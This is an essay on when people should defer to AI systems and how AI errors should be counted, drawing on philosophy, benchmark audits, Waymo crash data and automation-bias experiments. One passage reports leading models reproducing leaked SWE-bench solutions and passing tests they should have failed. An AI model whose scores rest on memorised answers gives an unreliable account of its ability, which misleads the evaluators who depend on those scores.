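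Lange presents this as a version of the evidence view. But the user simply defers when none of the four situations arises, and Grundmann's version of replacement has similar exceptions for unshared evidence, questions outside the expert's field and disagreement among experts. The two positions therefore differ less in practice than in name. On either view, a layperson should spend less effort second-guessing the diagnosis and more checking whether the system is a good source for this question and has the facts it needs.

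Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical testing come close. The first exception is hard to apply to a general chatbot because its users rarely know where its tested domain ends.

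### Relying on a process nobody fully understands

A doctor can usually say why she suspects dengue, but with many AI systems, nobody can fully trace how they reached an answer. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) uses Paul Humphreys's distinction between opacity and essential opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know everything relevant about it, though often she could learn. It is essentially opaque if she could never learn all of this because the process is too fast and complex for a human mind. Asking the developers won't solve this problem, because they have the same human limits.

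One response is to build a second program that explains the first. But Durán and Pozzi point out that the second program may also be biased or mistaken. If people need a third program to check the second, they face the same problem again.

According to computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek set out in 2018 for computer simulations, people can be justified in believing a system's outputs if it reliably produces good ones, and they can have evidence of its reliability without understanding how it works. Durán and Pozzi describe three kinds of evidence: technical evidence such as validation tests and error rates, how well the system and its data incorporate established science, and scrutiny by other researchers. For example, an AI system for drug discovery identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers didn't know how the system had arrived at this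 recommendation, but they warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients. The team using the system then improved the recommendation by advising caution for those patients.

A reliable system can still fail badly. Durán and Pozzi imagine one that tells a patient with cancer she is healthy, but still counts as reliable because it is usually right. They also worry that people rarely have all the relevant evidence about a system, so the few indicators they do have may influence them too much.

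It can also be hard to know which track record matters. In a country where dengue is rare, a system that never suggests dengue will be right about nearly every fever. The woman needs to know how accurate it is for people who have just returned from the tropics. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that gives scientifically valuable outputs "more often than not". That is a low standard for a diagnosis, where a mistake can do serious harm.

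Koskinen's deeper objection is that an essentially opaque system leaves scientists with no accountable person to trust. Scientists constantly use results they can't check themselves, and many philosophers think this is acceptable only because they can trust the people who produced them. Those people document their work, submit it to review, and can be blamed for fraud or carelessness. Similarly, a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust someone who does and who takes responsibility for it. Nobody understands an essentially opaque system well enough to do this, or to take full, informed responsibility for the value judgments built into it, such as how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer. Good test results show that the system works, but they don't provide someone who understands it and can answer for it.

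This objection is more convincing about responsibility than about belief. Koskinen herself notes that researchers' own thinking is not fully transparent to them, and no colleague can inspect how a radiologist spots a tumour. Colleagues can compare her readings, or a machine's, with what surgeons later find. But Koskinen is right that somebody must answer for the checking. A hospital could test a system on its own patients, publish the errors and accept liability for them. This would repair part of the chain, although the hospital might still be unable to explain why the system misread a particular scan.

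### How can a novice recognise an expert?

This leaves the woman with the novice's problem. She needs a source with more knowledge of fevers than she has, but she knows so little about them that it is hard to tell which sources qualify. The American judge Learned Hand raised the same problem for courts, where jurors may have to choose between two expert witnesses on a subject they need experts to explain.

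Even finding an expert may not be enough to make deference reasonable. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) distinguishes expertise from authority on a particular question, which depends on whether the expert's belief about that question is well founded. An excellent doctor who has picked up the wrong chart is still an expert, but has no authority on what is wrong with the patient. Similarly, evidence that a chatbot is good at medicine doesn't show that a given reply is well founded.

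Still, people can often judge the results of a skill they don't have. In Grundmann's example, only an astronomer can predict when a comet will return, but anyone can look up that night and see whether it has. A person can check a source this way and still defer to it. In a later book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann argues that experts' testimony can make laypeople's own reasoning about a question unusable, but that the experts' authority remains open to scrutiny.

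A user's own experience with a chatbot is a weak track record. A system that gets one answer in ten wrong will still answer 20 questions in a row correctly about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). She may also misjudge its successes, since most fevers go away whatever anyone advises. Independent tests are better because they can cover thousands of cases with known answers. She should look for tests of the current version, on questions like hers, by people who don't profit from the result. She still faces the novice's problem when deciding whether to trust the testers, but it is easier here because other specialists can check their work and expose bad tests. Agreement among several sources also helps if they reached their answers independently, but two chatbots that learned from much the same text may share a mistake.

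Lackey also suggests that when I can't tell which of two human experts is more reliable, I can choose the one who explains things clearly, listens to my concerns and answers my questions thoughtfully. These are sensible things to look for in a hospital's ethics consultant, but they are poor guides to a chatbot's accuracy. A person who can answer a string of follow-up questions about dengue has probably studied it, whereas a chatbot can produce patient, well-organised answers even when they are wrong.

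### Moral questions and matters of taste

Suppose the woman's father has dementia and refuses to leave his house, and she asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move him into a care home against his will. The answer depends partly on medical questions, such as how likely he is to fall, and she can defer on those as she might about her fever. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring on the moral part, even to a reliable source.

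One reason is that she might get the right answer without understanding it. Jäger describes understanding as a grasp of how the parts of a complex whole are connected, which usually includes seeing how strong the reasons for and against a view are. A patient taking the right antibiotic can do without this understanding. But if the daughter moves her father only because a chatbot approved, she can't justify the decision to him, and she won't know whether it still holds if his condition changes. We also expect a good person to do the right thing because she sees why it is right, and the daughter would be acting without seeing this.

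Another reason is that moral experts are unusually hard to identify. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's observation that we have no independent way to check who gets moral questions right that isn't itself seriously controversial. Testing an AI system doesn't solve this problem, because the testers have to score its answers against somebody's moral opinions.

Defenders of moral deference reply that our own judgment can be worse. The daughter may be exhausted, or stand to inherit the house. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey also quotes, argues that someone who suspects herself of bias can't rely on further reflection to remove it, since she may only find excuses for what she already wanted to do. She can avoid this by taking advice. Lackey gives the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. She can accept the colleague's judgment now and try to understand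 it later. It would be strange to tell her to ignore the colleague until she understood every case herself.

This reply shows that moral deference isn't always a fault, but it doesn't solve the problem of identification. The person in Lackey's example already knows that her colleague is good at this, while the daughter has no comparable evidence about the chatbot. She would do better to use it as what Jäger calls a "Socratic" authority, who helps people see how their own reasons fit together and introduces new ones without necessarily knowing the answer. If the chatbot points out that her father might accept a live-in carer, she can judge that for herself.

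One objection to deferring on matters of taste is that people should judge from their own experience. If a chatbot describes a film as beautiful, a viewer has some reason to see it, but it would be odd for her to tell her friends that it is beautiful before she has seen it. She can follow the recommendation without making that judgment, though. She only has to expect to enjoy the film, and a system with a long record of her choices may predict this better than she can. Afterwards, she is the one who can say whether the prediction was right. Grundmann makes an exception to expert authority for what people know by introspection, so a patient in terrible pain can reject a doctor's claim, based on a brain scan, that she feels none. By the same reasoning, no record of good recommendations could give a system the authority to tell the viewer that she had enjoyed a film that bored her.

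## When does a wrong output count as a mistake?

Suppose a blood test shows that the woman who waited another day had dengue. The chatbot's advice now looks wrong, but whether it was a mistake depends on what it should have advised given the information it had. If she had mentioned her trip to the tropics, it should probably have told her to see a doctor. If she hadn't, waiting may have been good advice for nearly everyone who sent the same message.

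Philosophers have offered few definitions of a mistake. *On the nature of mistakes in nature* (Austin, Oderberg and Hill, 2025) proposes one as a starting point. An agent makes a mistake when it is supposed to bring about some state in particular circumstances but does nothing or brings about something else. An owl that flees from a harmless caterpillar disguised as a snake has made a mistake, because it was supposed to eat the caterpillar.

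A bad result counts as a mistake only if the agent had a goal, so someone who strolls through a forest with no destination can't get lost. It also depends on the circumstances, since swinging a cricket bat wildly is generally fine at the wicket but a mistake at the dinner table. The agent must also have been able to act differently. A pitcher plant that stays open in dry air loses water it needs, but staying open couldn't be a mistake if pitcher plants had no lids. Similarly, a symptom checker that can only answer "cold" or "influenza" makes no mistake when it fails to recognise dengue, though the people who chose its list of diseases or the clinic that offered it to travellers may have made one.

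Finally, the mistake has to come from the agent's own activity. Austin and colleagues define this condition loosely enough that plants and single cells meet it, but they are writing about organisms, and it is unclear whether a chatbot would meet it. Most practical questions don't depend on the answer. A hospital needs to know what a diagnostic tool was supposed to do and whether it did it, even if, strictly speaking, only the tool's makers can make mistakes.

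In machine learning, "error" has a narrower meaning. *Loss* (Campolo, 2025) traces the history of this meaning back to astronomy. For nineteenth-century astronomers, an error was the distance between a measurement and an unknown true value. Machine-learning developers often start instead with examples that come with the desired answer, called a label. In 1961 Frank Rosenblatt, who had designed an early neural network called the perceptron, described error as the difference between the obtained response and the desired one. Developers now measure this difference with a formula called a loss function, and they train a system by adjusting the system to reduce the loss.

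The formula used to score errors affects which ones count as large. Suppose a system predicts how many days a fever will last, and the label says five. Under 0–1 loss, every wrong answer scores 1, whether the system predicts four days or ten. Under squared loss, four days scores 1 and ten days scores 25. Both formulas compare the output with the label, so if the label is false, or suits a different purpose from the user's, an output can match it and still be a mistake.

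### When the answer key is wrong

Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, to compare AI systems. The system receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. The reference standard is a set of tests withheld from the system, and evaluators count the fix as right only if it passes all of them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gave, so a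 working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One description mentioned a single bug, but its tests covered three.

The benchmark counts a fix as an error if it uses the wrong name, but it is hard to call this a mistake because the task didn't specify a name.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model. The flawed problems number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all the others were sound, a system that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tests may have caused a large share of the remaining failures.

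Some systems also passed tests they should almost certainly have failed. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions, which must have been in the models' training data. One model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted, and linked it to a later version of the software. Leaked answers can therefore make a system look better than it is, just as a faulty answer key can make it look worse.

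Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It had previously estimated that 5–10% of the problems, or 25 to 50 of them, contained errors. OpenAI found well over that number in the hardest quarter alone. Three people had already reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Human engineers marked 249 of the 731 tasks as broken, while a process that relied mostly on AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, marked 200. The two reviews differed most over tests lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong,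 reports a separate audit in which 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That range doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's figures, because a task with lenient tests is broken but can still be solved. The audits show, though, that competent reviewers can disagree about which answers should count as right.

Programmers can settle many of these disputes by running the code. This is harder in medicine, where the label on a patient's scan is often a doctor's opinion. When a system disagrees with that label, the scorer records an error, though sometimes the doctor was wrong. Anyone who compares two systems by their error rates should find out who labeled the data, especially if the rates differ by only a few points.

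### The same words in a brief and in a novel

Whether an output counts as a mistake can depend on what it is for. Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph in which a judge condemns a negligent landlord, and it invents a quotation from the judge. If a lawyer wanted the paragraph for a legal brief, the quotation is a serious mistake, because courts expect quotations to be real. The same text would suit a novelist who had asked for a courtroom scene, because she wanted the dialogue to be invented.

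Users don't always state their purpose. If someone asks for "a strong quote from a judge about landlords", the system has to respond without knowing whether the quote is for a legal brief or a novel. Most people who ask for a quotation presumably want a real one, so an invented one is a mistake unless the system says it is invented. It would also be a mistake to refuse to invent a quote for a novelist because no such judgment exists. Some cases fall awkwardly in between, such as a novel about a real judge, where readers may accept invented dialogue but not an invented ruling.

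It can also be unclear whose purpose sets the standard. In *What Does It Mean When Machine Learning Makes a Mistake?*, Kirmer contrasts chatbots with a model that predicts house prices. The price model's developers and users both want accurate predictions, and they can measure how close each one came. Kirmer says a chatbot's developers train it to produce text like a person's. If it writes an eloquent paragraph explaining that the moon is made of green cheese, users will call that a mistake, but she says it isn't one because the output met its training goal.

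She is probably right about why users are so often surprised, but a training goal is a strange standard for judging the finished product. Even if a clockmaker cares only about handsome dials, a clock that runs an hour slow is wrong, because people buy clocks to tell the time. Developers also now train chatbots partly on whether their answers are correct, which makes it harder to say that truth was never the aim. A wrong answer is still a mistake even if a user could have predicted it from how the developer trained the system.

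### False alarms that follow from good decisions

Even with a perfect answer key and an agreed purpose, some errors can matter more than others. Campolo quotes the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1939 that in industrial production one could often express the importance of an error in money. When errors differ in importance, the best decision may be one that usually turns out to be wrong.

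Take a clinic that has to decide which feverish patients to call in for a blood test. Calling in a healthy patient, a false alarm, costs 1 unit of time and worry. Failing to call in a patient who has a dangerous infection, a miss, costs 99 units. If p is the probability that a patient has the infection, calling her in has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and leaving her at home has an expected cost of p × 99. Calling her in is better when

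p × 99 > (1 − p) × 1

which is true when p is above 1/100, or 1%. In general, the threshold is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose that 100 patients each have a 2% chance of being infected, and that two of them are. Calling in everyone produces 98 false alarms, for a total loss of 98 units, while calling in no one produces two misses, for a total loss of 198. If we score the policies as yes-or-no predictions of infection, calling in everyone is right 2% of the time and calling in no one is right 98% of the time. Someone who compared them on accuracy alone would therefore choose the policy with about twice the loss.

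Given these costs, the clinic is right to test a patient with a 2% risk, even if the test comes back clear and she feels that the clinic made a mistake. It did make an error in the sense that it treated her as a possible case and she wasn't one. A patient with a 0.5% risk should stay at home, and about one such patient in 200 will turn out to be infected. The clinic's decision about that patient was also correct, although it will be much harder to explain to her family.

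Guo and colleagues make the same complaint about using hindsight to score people who follow advice. The complaint doesn't excuse every false alarm. A system that gives a 2% risk to patients whose real risk is 0.1% will send many people for pointless tests, and its developers can't defend those tests by pointing to the threshold. People can also disagree about how much weight to give each harm. The clinic pays for the blood tests, while the patient bears most of the harm of a miss, so they may reasonably prefer different thresholds. If a patient who hates needles rates the burden of a test at 5 units instead of 1, her threshold rises to 5/104, or about 4.8%, and with a 2% risk she should stay at home.

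### Guessing when the answer isn't known

A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question should guess if there is no penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses marks, she may do better to leave the question blank. The same applies to AI systems, and the marking scheme partly determines which of them looks best.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusing to answer. A score of 0 means that a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses one, a model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses w points, it should answer only when the chance is above

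w / (1 + w)

With a penalty of nine points, the threshold is 90%. It works like the clinic's threshold, except that here the possible harm comes from a wrong answer.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. In one set of results, the lowest rates were 17% and 22%, for two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20, and 25%, for a model called MiMo-V2.5-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly, at 57%, but was not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

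A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In another set of results, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. An invented comparison shows how this can happen. Each of these systems faces 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20/40 = 50% | 60/80 = 75% |
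| System B | 10 | 1 | 89 | 1/90 = 1% | 10/11 = 91% |

System A gives six times as many correct answers as System B. If we subtract wrong answers from right ones, System A scores 40 and System B scores 9. But someone who can't check an answer has better reason to believe it if it comes from System B. She will still find System B nearly useless, because it declines 89 of her 100 questions.

Declining to answer can be a mistake under Austin and colleagues' definition, since an agent can make a mistake by failing to do what it was supposed to do. A medical chatbot that refuses to say whether a fever of 41 degrees is dangerous fails its user as surely as one that invents an answer. In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, declining is a worse choice than guessing.

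Much of the harm of a guess comes from presenting it as knowledge. If the chatbot tells the woman that it is unsure and that dengue is one possibility, she can act on that. But if it states its best guess as flatly as it states the boiling point of water, she can't tell that it is guessing. A scorer who marks only the final answer will treat both replies alike.

### Do equal error rates deserve equal trust?

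Suppose two sources answer the same questions, everyone accepts the answer key, and the sources are wrong equally often. The critics of "trustworthy AI" deny that this is enough reason to trust them equally, and their argument is more careful than a general suspicion of machines.

They reject a simple form of reliabilism, on which how well a system's output justifies a belief depends only on the system's error record. In their example, an oncologist says that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and an AI system with the same data says that she isn't. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the system in 990. On this view, the system's answer is better justified.

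The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks an error like this should shake our confidence in Roger's other answers, even though it barely changes his accuracy, because a person who understood what cubes are would not make it.

Neural networks have made errors of this kind. In an example from 2014, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers have also collected unaltered photographs that cause similar failures.

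From these cases, the critics argue as follows:

1. An error rate counts errors without describing them.
2. With people, we can usually get away with counting, because we make the same kinds of errors ourselves and have a fair idea of what a colleague's will be like.
3. A machine-learning system can make errors that no competent person would make, so this background knowledge doesn't apply to it.
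4. To know how far its output justifies a belief, we therefore need to know what its errors are like as well as how many it makes.

They call such errors strange. A strange error is caused by something in the input that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and it produces a result that people would find wildly wrong if they knew the truth. The quiz system that answered "Willy Wonka" to a clue about a man in a top hat made a bad error but probably not a strange one, since a human player could easily have said the same.

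The oncology example is an odd choice for this argument because it involves a yes-or-no question, and the critics themselves doubt that a yes-or-no answer can be wildly wrong. The system can do no more than say "ineligible" when the truth is "eligible", and the oncologist can make the same mistake. In a better example, which they mention later, a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour.

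It is also unclear how much Roger's hippopotamus should worry us. If he has been right about thousands of cubes, the next picture he calls a cube is very probably a cube. His absurd errors may be his safest, because anyone who checks the photograph will catch them, whereas an ordinary error, such as calling a slightly flattened box a cube, is much easier to miss. Strange errors are a bigger problem for someone who has delegated the decision and no longer checks each output, or who, like the patient with the tumour, cannot tell that "meningitis" is absurd.

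### Would it help to weigh errors by severity?

The obvious reply to the critics is to keep counting, but to give worse errors more weight. Suppose that the AI system's 10 errors are severe and cost 100 units each, while the oncologist's 50 are mild and cost 5 units each:

| | Errors in 1,000 cases | Cost of each | Total cost | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
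| Oncologist | 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.25 |

The system is wrong a fifth as often as the oncologist but does four times as much harm in total. A system with that error rate does more harm than the oncologist whenever its errors are, on average, more than five times as harmful. With a record like this, a patient would be right to prefer the oncologist, and the difference in harm is enough to explain why, without the notion of a strange error.

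Severity weighting therefore answers much of the argument, which shows that a plain error rate is a poor measure but not that every numerical measure would fail. Weighting also separates how strange an error is from how much harm it does. The hippopotamus example combines the two, but when they differ, the harm should count. A photo album that files a panda under gibbons has made a strange but harmless error, while overlooking a small tumour is a familiar error that can kill.

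But the weights can only cover errors that somebody has seen or imagined. Suppose a system has gone through 1,000 test cases without a catastrophic failure. If its true rate of such failures were 3 in 1,000, it would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so we can't confidently rule that rate out. If each failure were weighted at 1,000 units, that rate would add 3 units per case, three times the total in the table.

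The same arithmetic applies to the oncologist's 1,000 cases, but we know a great deal about oncologists beyond this one's record. Thousands of others have trained in the same way, and people have long experience of how doctors fail when they are tired, rushed or overconfident. We know much less about how a new system fails. This is the part of the critics' argument that severity weighting doesn't answer, but it seems to me to rest on missing evidence, so more evidence can weaken it. After 100,000 cases without a catastrophe, the corresponding limit falls to about 3 in 100,000, provided that later cases resemble the tested ones and nobody has changed the system.

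Humphreys suggested instead limiting how strange a system's answers can be. Scientists would agree on a measure of how far an answer is from the truth, based on people's judgments of similarity, and would accept only systems whose answers never go beyond a certain distance. A system that confuses gibbons with chimpanzees might pass, while one that confuses cubes with hippopotamuses would not. The critics object that no finite set of tests can prove that a system will never exceed the limit. They also argue that if the limit did exclude many systems, it would exclude some that are more accurate than those it let through. For example, a hospital that rejected a system for one absurd diagnosis and went back to doctors who miss more tumours would spare itself embarrassment but harm its patients.

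### Fewer crashes, and a closed freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis raise most of these questions at once. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. In November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) presents this safety record alongside the regulator's description of the freeway service as an "imminent hazard".

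Even counting crashes requires a standard. For years, companies with automated cars had to report minor contact that a human driver would never mention to the police, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a parking lot. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), estimated that only 22% of 736 reported crashes across several companies would normally have reached the police. After excluding the rest, the study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. These independent results support Waymo's own figure.

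The comparison has limits. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the result doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. Half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets, not freeways.

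On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on the US Route 101 freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, quotes the company as saying that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. A count of crashes would therefore leave those incidents out.

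These were still mistakes, because a car on a freeway is supposed to stay out of a closure where people are working. It is harder to say whether they were strange. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone in May says that he saw signs and flashing lights and that the car sped up. A competent driver wouldn't do that, which fits half of the critics' definition. The other half requires a cause that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and the news reports don't establish the cause. Three Waymo cars entered the same closure, which suggests that they shared a fault. When a drunk driver enters a construction zone, by contrast, the sober driver behind usually stops.

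The absence of injuries is weak evidence that the incursions were safe. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that a recall report in June had already described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones. If each had, for illustration, a 1% chance of killing a worker, twelve would still pass without a death 89% of the time (0.99¹²). A regulator who waited for crash statistics to show a problem would probably have to wait until someone died.

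By November, these errors were no longer a surprise, whatever caused them. Waymo had paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 3,900 cars and made changes, and the cars entered a closure again. This makes the ban easier to defend than it would have been after a single odd failure. California also limited the ban to the roads where the problem was, so the cars can still carry passengers on city streets, where the evidence for them is strong. To get back onto the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which it can't do by adding more safe miles on city streets.

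## How often do people follow wrong AI advice, or reject right advice?

Research on how often people reject wrong automated advice began in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people used automated aids in the cockpit. They described two kinds of error that come from a tendency to favour automated output, which they called automation bias. A pilot makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because no automated system warned her about it. She makes an error of commission when she follows an automated instruction that her other instruments contradict, for example by shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

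*Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' suggestion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. If a chatbot tells the woman with the fever to take an antibiotic she doesn't need, and she takes it, she makes an error of commission. If it leaves dengue off a list of possible causes, and she therefore never considers it, she makes an error of omission. Recent experiments mostly measure errors of commission, because researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and count the people who adopt it.

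### Puzzles with a planted wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried to solve seven puzzles. About a third worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one.

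These averages include the nearly half of puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect on those puzzles, consulting it raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when it was right (25.2 / 0.544) and lowered accuracy by about 27 points when it was wrong (14.3 / 0.528).

Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. The second figure is alarming, but it doesn't measure how often people abandoned right answers, because the researchers didn't record what participants thought before they asked. Many would have given the planted wrong answer anyway, such as that the ball cost 10 cents.

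The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer and were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from using a system as an aid while continuing to think, as one might use a calculator. Across their three experiments, with 1,372 people, when participants consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong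 7.1% of the time.

The researchers count the first group as having surrendered, but a final answer doesn't show how much thought went into it. Participants would count as having surrendered whether they worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing or copied the answer without reading the explanation. The experiments are convincing evidence that wrong answers spread from the chatbot to its users, but weaker evidence that the users had stopped thinking.

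### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave didn't measure how often people decline to answer when they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments on this with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered nearly all the questions wrong.

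In the first four experiments, participants could ask for the model's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. In the last three, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
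| Live model, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Same, with reminders of the payments | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% right with AI advice available. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

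The share of right answers fell by about 18 points. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would not have lowered that share, so the advice must also have replaced right answers that people knew or would have guessed.

Paying people had a small effect. In the experiment with reminders, participants who had access to advice and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, while declining every question would have lost them nothing. Participants who had money at stake but no advice got 27% right, declined 41% and lost about half a cent per question.

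Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to decline can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, so the conclusion doesn't follow. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered five of the six correctly. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect a chatbot to know the colour of a turtle. If she thought it was right about three times in four, a confidence of 76 would be appropriate.

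The experiments show that when a fluent answer is available, people's confidence depends heavily on how reliable they think its source is, and their own ignorance of the subject no longer leads them to decline. This works well if they have judged the source correctly, so the experiments don't show that people are foolish to ask chatbots about films. But people who misjudge the source have lost one of the few warnings that they might be wrong.

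### Are professionals any better at resisting wrong advice?

Doctors' knowledge should help them spot bad medical advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional sources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

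The doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. This gap of about 14 points is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap on them was about 29 points.

The trial compares flawed advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. Some of the gap may reflect how much good advice helped the other group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an often-cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same limitation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make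 the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI system was wrong if they could see what happened to their patients. They asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

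The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "less sensitive" ones. A typical doctor therefore left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and six or seven fewer of them recovered than if she had treated them all. On a scale from 0 to 100, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the "less sensitive" group. The correct rating was 50 for both, so the doctors were nearly right about the group they were more reluctant to treat.

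This may be because they had more to compare. They gave the drug to so many "highly sensitive" patients that a typical doctor saw only about three of them go without it. A doctor who follows a label closely can end up with too little evidence to tell when it is wrong.

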